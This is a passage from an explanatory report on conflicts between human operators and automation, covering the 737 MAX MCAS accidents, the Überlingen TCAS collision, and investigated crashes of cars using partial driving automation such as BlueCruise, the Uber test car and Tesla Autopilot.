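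Surprise is also different from lost flying skill. In a 2014 experiment, Casner and other colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more difficulty with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Hand-flying practice alone would therefore not address the harder, mental part of the problem flight 447's pilots faced, though they also lacked practice at handling the aircraft at high altitude.

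### The 737 MAX: an override that lasted five seconds

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

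1. While a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a set threshold.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for about 10 seconds in the accidents.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser.
4. If the reading was still too high 5 seconds after the pilot had used the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

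The pilot's override therefore expired after five seconds. This made some sense when the nose really was too high, but MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a broken sensor can show a high angle indefinitely. The aircraft had a second sensor that gave a different reading, but the software didn't compare the two. Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed. The Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019) calls the system "undisclosed".

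Reversing most of each automatic stabiliser movement wasn't enough, because the uncorrected parts added up. If a pilot reverses 80 per cent of each movement, then after five equal movements the stabiliser is as far out of position as if the pilot had ignored one completely. Responding to each movement also takes attention away from finding the cause.

#### Three crews, one fault

MCAS acted on a false reading on three flights:

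| Flight | Sensor disagreement | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several inputs, then cut electrical power to the trim | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 inputs, the last few only partly | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered two inputs and cut the power, but it later appears to have been back on | Crashed, 157 dead |

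On every flight, the false reading also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Other alerts came on because the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Each alert had its own checklist, and none of the checklists mentioned MCAS.

The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight succeeded because they found a way to stop the nose-down trim, even though they didn't understand its cause. The captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and moved two switches to cut off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, which identified the system at fault. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, with the stick shaker still going.

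The crew weren't especially fast, since they countered several inputs before reaching for the switches. They also had help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. One landing doesn't show how many other crews would have managed the same.

The next crew, on flight 610, never learned what the previous crew had found out. The previous captain reported some of the alerts to an engineer, but the defect entry was incomplete, according to KNKT, and nobody fixed the fault. The crew of flight 610 also stopped the inputs for almost two minutes when they extended the flaps, because MCAS worked only with the flaps up. There is no sign that they made the connection. In the six minutes after they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, or about once every 18 seconds.

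#### How quickly did Boeing expect pilots to respond?

Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and take "immediate action" to correct it. The NTSB found that Boeing used such assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and that they were consistent with the FAA's requirements and guidance. The NTSB's report does not define "immediate" in seconds, but a US House of Representatives committee that investigated the MAX reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

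On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic input lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began trimming against it about 3 seconds after it ended. His first correction with the trim switches came some 12 seconds after the stabiliser started to move, and it was only partial. This delay shows that he did not trim immediately, but it isn't a measure of his reaction time, because he may well have been pulling on the control column in the meantime.

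Because Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, the design needed less protection against a bad sensor. Manufacturers classify each possible failure by severity, and more severe failures require stronger safeguards. A failure that pilots will correct at once is considered less severe than one they may struggle with. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

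Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the broken sensor that could cause this movement. The test pilots therefore faced a single clear symptom, with no stick shaker and no warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots of the accident flights had to pick out that symptom from several others, at low altitude just after take-off.

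The usual remedy for a runaway stabiliser was to cut power to the electric trim, and Boeing expected pilots to recognise that continuous nose-down movement called for this. But MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently, stopping when a pilot used the trim switches and starting again five seconds later. Each time, a crew could reasonably think they had dealt with the problem.

#### What the NTSB recommended

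The NTSB, which was assisting the foreign investigations, sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019 about how regulators certify aircraft. It didn't analyse the pilots' actions. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB statement that what Boeing and the FAA had expected of pilots differed from what these crews did when several alarms went off at once.

Two recommendations asked the FAA to require Boeing, and then all other manufacturers of US-certified airliners, to reconsider every case in which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The manufacturers were to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and to change designs, procedures or training where necessary. A third recommendation asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators.

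In the other four recommendations, the NTSB urged the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its certification rules. It also urged the FAA to set standards for systems that help pilots see which problem to deal with first, and then require airliners to have them. According to the NTSB, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The board also compared the MAX crews' difficulties with those of the crew of flight 447, where a single fault had likewise produced many messages with no clear priority.

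#### The second crash as a test of clearer rules

Better information might have saved Lion Air 610. The earlier crew had shown that the trim switches worked, and the accident crew had several minutes to use them. Karmini and Mason (2019), in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, report that the Indonesian investigators blamed the crash partly on nobody having told the pilots how to respond quickly to this malfunction, and also on the design and the maintenance.

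After that crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018. In it, the agency described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told crews to cut power to the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches that cut this power and appear to have used them.

The aircraft still crashed. When the pilots cut power to the stabiliser trim, the stabiliser was still set partly nose-down. The switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the electric trim they needed to correct it, so the captain had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two short inputs from the pilots' electric trim, which could have worked only with the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

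The crew arguably broke the rule by turning the power back on, and obeying it might have saved them. To obey it, though, they would have had to keep pulling on the column or move the stabiliser by hand, which is hard at high speed. The instruction was clear about which switches to use, but following it safely also depended on trimming the aircraft first, while a false stall warning was shaking the column. A clearer rule could have improved the odds on this flight, but only a different design would have removed the danger.

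### What regulators changed

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. Boeing had redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once for each genuine episode of high angle of attack, and never pushes the nose down so far that pilots can't counter it with the control column. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. The design changes reduce the risk more than the training does, because they keep the aircraft controllable even when pilots respond slowly.

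Training changed in response to flight 447 and other accidents in which crews lost control. The BEA had found that the pilots' stall exercises took place at low altitude and that trainees knew what was coming. It asked EASA to require practice at high altitude and add surprise to the scenarios. European airlines have had to train pilots regularly to prevent and recover from upsets since 2016, and their crew training now covers startle and surprise. US airlines have had to include full stalls in simulator training since 2019. But an exercise on a published syllabus is hard to keep surprising, which was the weakness Casner and his colleagues had found.

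Regulators have moved more slowly on alerts. According to the NTSB, the BEA's proposal for a dedicated warning was closed by February 2019, with the response rated only "partially adequate". In 2020, the US Congress passed a law barring the FAA from certifying new airliners after two years unless their alerting systems helped crews decide what to deal with first. Two more versions of the MAX were still uncertified at the December 2022 deadline. Congress exempted them but required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Airlines must fit both to the MAX aircraft they already fly within three years after the largest version, the MAX 10, is certified.

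## Who has priority when human and machine instructions conflict?

Pilots sometimes get clear but conflicting instructions from a machine and a person. This happened on the night of 1 July 2002 above Überlingen, in southern Germany, where two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before then, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend that the pilots carry out by hand. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. But TCAS does not account for air traffic controllers' instructions, and in 2002 controllers learned of an advisory only if a pilot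 reported it by radio.

### Überlingen, second by second

A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft was flying west, both at 36,000 feet and under Zurich air traffic control. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, one controller was handling the traffic while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations to deal with a delayed Airbus, his phone line to the Airbus's destination was faulty, and the visual conflict alert was unavailable. He told the Tupolev to descend about a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required 1,000 feet apart.

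| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 s | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 s | As he finishes, TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev is already starting down |
| 34 s | The Boeing's captain disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 s | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is commanding a climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
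| 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 s | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster, and its captain complies |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster; the copilot points this out again |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew were paying attention, and had noticed the Boeing on their display and begun discussing where it was more than a minute before the collision. Their instructor ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. The copilot, who had no official role on the flight, questioned the order, but the controller's second call cut the discussion short. The controller repeated his instruction only because nobody had acknowledged it the first time, but the BFU thinks the pilots took the repetition as confirmation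 that they should descend.

The controller then believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture didn't show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision.

#### Either instruction would have worked

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the conflict mattered. The Boeing took 14 seconds after the advisory to reach the commanded 1,500 feet per minute, losing about 150 feet as it did so. At that rate it would have lost another 550 feet in the remaining 22 seconds, or 700 feet in total. Suppose that the Tupolev could have climbed equally well. The vertical gaps would then have been roughly:

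| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | 1,400 feet | 700 feet |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | 1,100 feet |

These figures are approximate, and TCAS might have eased its commands once the gap was large enough. But the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed only the controller. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

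### Rules that pointed both ways

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, had not clearly told pilots which instruction to follow. National regulators and manufacturers had filled the gap in different ways, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports. BFU compared the documents then in force, including these:

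| Document | Guidance |
|---|---|
| ICAO rules of the air | Right-of-way rules don't relieve pilots of their duty to avoid a collision, including by following TCAS |
| ICAO flight procedures | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict |
| ICAO technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory |
| European Joint Aviation Authorities leaflet | If a controller's instruction conflicts with an advisory, pilots should follow the advisory |
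| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with their clearance |
| Tupolev flight manual | Keeping a lookout and obeying controllers matter most, but manoeuvring against an advisory is prohibited |

The clearest ICAO wording was in a volume of mainly technical specifications, where few pilots would look for it. The Tupolev's manual prohibited what the crew did, but it also ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS and listed the response to a climb advisory under the heading "recommendation to the crew". A pilot with half a minute to act could not be expected to reconcile those passages.

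Russia's right-of-way rules, which didn't apply in German airspace, may also have made descending seem natural. They required a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same altitude to descend, and the Boeing was on the Tupolev's left.

Training is another possible explanation. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS and passed a test, but their airline had no TCAS-equipped simulator, and neither pilot at the controls had ever followed a real advisory. A clearer manual alone might therefore not have made them reverse a descent they had just begun.

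### The warning from Japan

A similar conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing towards the altitude of a DC-10 from the same airline. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that a trainee controller had mixed up the two flights and told the 747 to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747 followed the controller and the DC-10 followed TCAS, so both descended.

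The 747's captain could see the DC-10. He later explained that he had already begun to descend and feared his aircraft might stall if he pulled up with so little engine power. He also believed the controller understood the whole traffic situation. The supervising controller then tried to help, but first called a flight that didn't exist.

The aircraft passed each other 36 seconds after the 747's climb advisory, the same interval as at Überlingen. The captain estimated they were about 10 metres apart vertically. Of the 677 people on the two aircraft, 100 were injured, all of them on the 747 during its evasive manoeuvres.

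The investigators published an interim report in June 2001, a year before the Überlingen collision, with safety proposals for Japan's transport minister. Their final report, dated 11 days after the collision, asked ICAO to tell pilots explicitly to comply with advisories and to explain the danger of manoeuvring against them. Fullbrook (2002) reported that they wanted TCAS to take precedence over controllers. The danger was therefore known before Überlingen, but the formal request to change the international rule came too late to prevent the collision.

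ICAO changed its flight procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory.

### Three ways to decide who wins

The TCAS rule gives the machine priority in one defined emergency. Designers can also give priority to the human in every case, or to whichever input is latest or strongest.

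#### The human always wins

The pilot has priority over a conventional autopilot and can disconnect it at any time without having to show that it has made a mistake. Level 2 systems in cars also generally give way to the driver's steering and pedals. This protects people from faulty automation but offers no protection if the pilot or driver is wrong or has passed out.

#### The machine wins in an emergency

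Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or become too absorbed in a target to notice the ground. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre, but doesn't need to approve it. In 2016, the system rescued an unconscious student pilot whose F-16 was diving.

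The system can wait until almost the last moment because it doesn't need an answer from the pilot. Imagine a fighter diving at 45° and 250 m/s. In a 5 g pull-up, about 4 g is left to bend the flight path after allowing for gravity, so the path follows a circle with a radius of

250² ÷ (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m

Levelling out then takes 1,590 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 470 metres of height. Each second spent waiting for a response would take another 177 metres. A system that gave the pilot two seconds to respond would therefore have to sound its alarm about 350 metres higher, where a pilot might be diving on purpose. A system that acts later is less likely to interrupt such a dive.

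#### The latest or strongest input wins

Emergency braking systems in cars often follow whichever braking command is stronger, the driver's or the car's. If the driver brakes gently but the car calculates that a crash is imminent, it brakes harder. UN rules also require that the driver be able to interrupt automatic braking, for example by pressing the accelerator all the way down. This lets the driver accelerate out of danger or override a false alarm.

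If the latest input takes priority, control can pass back and forth without being settled. On the 737 MAX, the pilots and the trim software could each undo the other's inputs.

### Overriding the automation by accident

A car can detect that a driver has pressed the accelerator, but not whether they meant to. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may press harder as the car speeds up, and the car may treat this as a deliberate override. A light touch can also cause an accidental override. Drivers in Kim's road study switched off Level 2 automation this way by touching a pedal.

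A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows why investigators need to distinguish a driver's input from what the driver intended. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that a driver had engaged Full Self Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, in a Tesla Model 3. Vehicle data indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car went straight on at a junction where the road required a right turn, and hit a house at more than 70 mph, where the speed limit was 30 mph. Someone in the house died, and the driver had minor injuries.

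These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause or said why the driver pressed the pedal. The system was not Autopilot, which is a separate Tesla product. The victim's relatives used that name, saying the driver had told police he was using Autopilot, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

Some cars limit acceleration, mainly at parking speeds, when a driver floors the pedal with an obstacle just ahead. This is harder to get right at higher speeds, because a driver may need full power to escape a collision. Requiring a second action to confirm the override would prevent some mistakes but would also delay drivers who had good reason to intervene.

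### Should the priority rule be fixed?

The best argument for a fixed rule is that people don't have time to work out which instruction is right. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but the BFU concluded that they couldn't safely judge its altitude or flight path by eye in the dark. Asking the controller to resolve the conflict would have taken time they needed to manoeuvre. A fixed rule also lets each crew predict what the other will do, which matters even if neither source is always right.

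But a fixed rule can require people to follow the wrong instruction. At Überlingen, TCAS made the situation worse when it instructed the Boeing to descend faster, because the Tupolev was descending too. The system could reverse its advice only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. It never did so because the two aircraft were descending at almost the same altitude.

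The near-collision in Japan strengthens this objection. About six seconds before the aircraft passed, the DC-10's pilots began to pull up, although TCAS was still commanding a descent. At about the same time, the 747's crew lowered their aircraft's nose further. The DC-10's crew probably helped prevent a collision by abandoning the TCAS advice they had been following. They were able to do this in daylight with the other aircraft in view, conditions the crews at Überlingen did not have.

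TCAS also has limits that no priority rule can remove. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so in principle it could send a crew towards one that only the controller knows about. Crews also sometimes have too little time to follow its instructions. FlightGlobal reports that in October 2000 turbulence disconnected an Airbus A340's autopilot and triggered its flight protections, and the aircraft climbed too fast for the crew of an A330 above it to respond to TCAS.

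These cases don't justify letting each crew choose which instruction to follow, since that is how both Japan Airlines aircraft ended up descending. It is better to design the machine to detect when a crew isn't following its advice. Since December 2015, Europe has required airliners to carry an updated version of TCAS that can reverse its commands when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending at nearly the same height, as happened at Überlingen.

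ICAO's exception for advisories that would endanger the aircraft also lets crews use their judgement. The drawback is that the 747's captain, who feared a stall, might have invoked it and kept descending. Narrowing the exception would make more crews follow advisories, but it could force a crew to attempt a manoeuvre its aircraft can't perform.

Machine priority is easier to justify when the machine coordinates more than one aircraft. A pilot who ignores TCAS may fly into an aircraft whose crew are following its instructions. There was much less reason for the 737 MAX's faulty trim software to keep overriding the pilots, because stopping it didn't interfere with any other aircraft's manoeuvre.

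## What do investigated road crashes show about late intervention?

In many road crashes involving partial automation, neither the driver nor the car acted until it was too late, whereas the pilots at Überlingen had to choose between conflicting instructions. Investigations of these road crashes have an advantage over experiments because the drivers had no reason to expect a test. But investigators study only failures, so their cases can't show how often drivers step in on time.

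### San Antonio: twelve seconds in plain view

In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and neither the Ford nor its driver reacted before the crash. The Honda was stationary in the centre lane of a motorway, and its driver died. According to the NTSB, the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. With the braking assumed in the earlier 120 km/h example, the Ford's driver had about 9 seconds before he needed to brake hard.

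Another driver, whose car had no cruise control, had just changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda. She said she narrowly missed it, so the hazard was not easy to recognise even for someone driving manually. Drivers on a quiet motorway at night don't expect a stopped car.

#### Why the Ford didn't brake

Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range, sensors are more likely to misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and Ford was concerned that unnecessary braking would endanger the traffic behind.

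Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that works at any speed above 3 mph, but it activates only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed. Neither function was therefore likely to respond in that situation.

The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold. It did say that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, and that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night. But a driver whose car had braked for stopped traffic at 60 mph could not have learned from the manual that it wouldn't at 70 mph, the speed limit on that road.

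#### How BlueCruise calls for attention

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to judge where the driver is looking. Its alerts escalate like this:

1. After 5 seconds of continuously looking away from the road, the driver gets a message on the instrument display. A chime accompanies it unless the driver is already looking at that display.
2. If the first alert was only visual, the chime follows 3 seconds later.
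3. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel.
4. Finally, the car brakes. It slows to 10 km/h if it can see the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, or stops completely if it can't see the lines.

In hands-on mode, the car also displays a message after 15 seconds without any force on the steering wheel.

The sequence reset too easily. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds was normally enough to restart the 5-second timer. A driver could alternate indefinitely between looking away for 5 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 seconds, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away without getting an alert.

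None of these alerts is a takeover request. They ask the driver to look at the road, and a driver who glances up has done what the car can check. The San Antonio driver got two of them:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 s | First alert, with message and chime |
| About 12 s | The Honda comes into clear view |
| 8 s | Second alert, with message and chime |
| 5.0–3.6 s | Driver looks at the centre screen |
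| 3.6–3.2 s | Driver looks at the road |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Driver looks at the centre screen |
| 1.6–1.2 s | Driver looks at the road |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Driver looks at the centre screen |
| 0.2–0 s | Driver looks at the road |

The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB says his forward glances in that time totaled at most 0.4 seconds in its description of the data, but 1 second in its analysis. The separate glances add up to 1 second, so 0.4 seconds is probably the length of the longest glances.

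When the second alert came, the Honda was already in view and the driver had about 5 seconds before he needed to brake hard, which is longer than the average takeover in experiments. The alert was about his attention and happened to come early enough that he could have prevented the crash, but it gave him no reason to think that this particular glance mattered.

He had followed a more specific instruction earlier in the trip. BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-on mode with a message to hold the wheel, and he did so within 2 seconds each time. Two responses are weak evidence, but they suggest that he wasn't simply ignoring the car.

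#### Would a stricter monitor have helped?

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets a tougher standard for its top ratings. The monitoring system must alert a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds. It must also detect repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds away from the road within 30 seconds, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count.

The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This adds the 4 seconds in the last five to between 5 and 8 seconds for each alert. However, the glance that triggers an alert comes before the alert, so most of the first glance took place more than 30 seconds before impact. Within the last 30 seconds, the data establish only

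1 + (5 to 8) + 4 = 10 to 13 s

The data have gaps, so he may have looked away for longer. Even the lowest figure reaches Euro NCAP's 10-second threshold, but he may have looked at the road for 2 seconds in between, which would have reset the count. It is therefore uncertain whether that rule would have produced an alert in time.

The 3-second rule would more clearly have made a difference. It would have alerted him 10 to 13 seconds before impact instead of 8, though he might have responded in the same way. The 2-second reset matters more here, because such brief glances wouldn't have counted as attention under it.

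#### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the driver's distraction and overreliance, and listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The driver had told Ford that he was definitely paying attention, but he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The board ruled out unfamiliarity with BlueCruise because the driver had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown that he knew the system when he spoke to Ford. This is reasonable evidence that he knew he had to supervise the car, but weak evidence that he knew about the 65 mph threshold, and he declined to be interviewed by the board. He was looking at a screen when he should have been braking, so a better manual could have helped only if it had made him watch the road more carefully beforehand.

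### Philadelphia: drunk, speeding and apparently attentive

Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota in Philadelphia. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimates the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal threshold of 0.08, and says cannabis may have impaired her further.

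The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the road for the last five seconds before impact. But a picture its camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put someone in the same position in another Mach-E and found that the system classified looking at a phone there as looking at the road.

Her speed also greatly reduced the time she had to respond. The road's geometry allowed a clear view of the Hyundai from about 160 metres. At 71 mph, she had about 2.4 seconds before she needed to brake hard, at 6 m/s². At 45 mph, she would have had 6.3 seconds. She may have had less than 2.4 seconds, because a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them at first.

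The Ford's own sensors registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of 0, while emergency braking required a level of 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the data don't show whether the warning sounded.

The NTSB blamed the driver's impairment, along with distraction caused by her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It also criticised Ford for letting BlueCruise run so far above the speed limit. Ford offered a function that adjusted the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers didn't have to switch it on, and could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. Clearer takeover rules would probably have done little for this driver, whereas a lower speed would have given her and the car more time to react.

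### Tempe: the second in which nobody told the operator

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software, with a paid operator in the driving seat. The NTSB's 2019 investigation report reconstructed what the software did:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
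| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2–2.6 s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software starts a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
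| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software detected the pedestrian early but couldn't predict where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

Uber added the one-second delay to prevent the car from braking hard for false alarms. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But no alert sounded during that second, so the design relied on the operator to notice the hazard herself. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the software only sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually.

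It was already too late to stop, but the delay still made the impact faster. If the car had braked at 6 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at between 20 and 25 mph instead of 39 mph. This estimate ignores the time the brakes take to build up force. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, and it identified the operator's distraction as the main cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to protect them against complacency. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

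That finding seems fair but incomplete. The operator's job was to watch the road, and Herzberg was ahead of her for several seconds. But an operator who relied on the alert could not have taken over in time, because it left her only 0.2 seconds.

### Anhui: a fast takeover that was still too late

The driver of a Xiaomi SU7 responded much faster. On 29 March 2025, the car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, eastern China, killing all three people in it. Roadworks had closed that side of the road and diverted traffic onto the other.

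A few days later, Xiaomi published a brief timeline from the car's data. The car was travelling at 116 km/h with its Level 2 motorway assistance on. At 22:44:24, it warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow. By 22:44:25, the driver had taken control and was steering and braking. The car crashed between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, and the last speed Xiaomi could confirm was 97 km/h.

The driver therefore had between 2 and 4 seconds from the warning to the impact, and took over after about one. At an average speed of 107 km/h, the car covered between 59 and 118 metres in that time. Stopping from 116 km/h at 6 m/s² takes about 87 metres. Even in the more favourable case, the driver had to be braking fully within

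(118 − 87) ÷ 32.2 ≈ 1 s

In the less favourable case, the car could not have stopped even with full braking from the moment of the warning. The recorded brake pedal position was only 31 to 38 per cent, so harder braking might have reduced the impact. But a driver who has just looked up can't be expected to know at once how hard to brake.

The car had issued a distraction warning about 16 minutes before the crash and told the driver to hold the wheel about 8 minutes before it. These alerts suggest that her attention had lapsed at times but don't show where she was looking in the last few seconds. At Level 2, she was also responsible for noticing the roadworks without a warning. All the times come from the manufacturer, which had an interest in how the public understood the crash. If they are right, this driver responded faster than the average participant in a simulator.

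### Autopilot: hazards in view, and nobody braking

NHTSA has examined far more crashes, though in less detail. In August 2021, it began investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on. By June 2022, it had analysed 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

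A driver can do almost nothing in that time, so the handover was useless. But the short handover doesn't explain why the drivers were late, because where video was available, they could have seen the emergency scene for an average of 8 seconds. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, none of the drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

Fortune (2022) reports that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required. The car could check that they followed this rule, but they still failed to take over in time, which the rule was meant to ensure. Similarly, on Volvo's test track, some drivers crashed with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the obstacle.

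When it closed the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA had identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran into something ahead. They included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. In 109 crashes, the data were good enough to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 s | 50 | 46% |
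| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| More than 10 s | 19 | 17% |

Lack of time can't explain the crashes in the last group. The first group is harder to judge, because some attentive drivers would also brake too late if a hazard appeared only 4 seconds ahead at 120 km/h. Inattention may therefore explain a smaller share of the 109 crashes than the overall finding suggests.

NHTSA also counted 111 crashes in which a Tesla left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automated steering. These look more like mode confusion, since some drivers may have believed the car was still steering. A driver who knew the automated steering was off would have had a strong reason to hold the wheel properly.

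#### A gap between expectation and ability

NHTSA's conclusion about Autopilot differs in emphasis from the NTSB's findings on BlueCruise. The regulator described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision.

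This comes closer to blaming unclear rules, because a manufacturer can't treat foreseeable misuse simply as the driver's mistake. But the instruction to pay attention at all times was clear enough. It conflicted with drivers' experience of a car that steered itself for long periods and allowed inattention.

Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks. Digital Trends (2026) reports that the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, after crashes involving cars that already had it.

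### When the car may not know that it can't see

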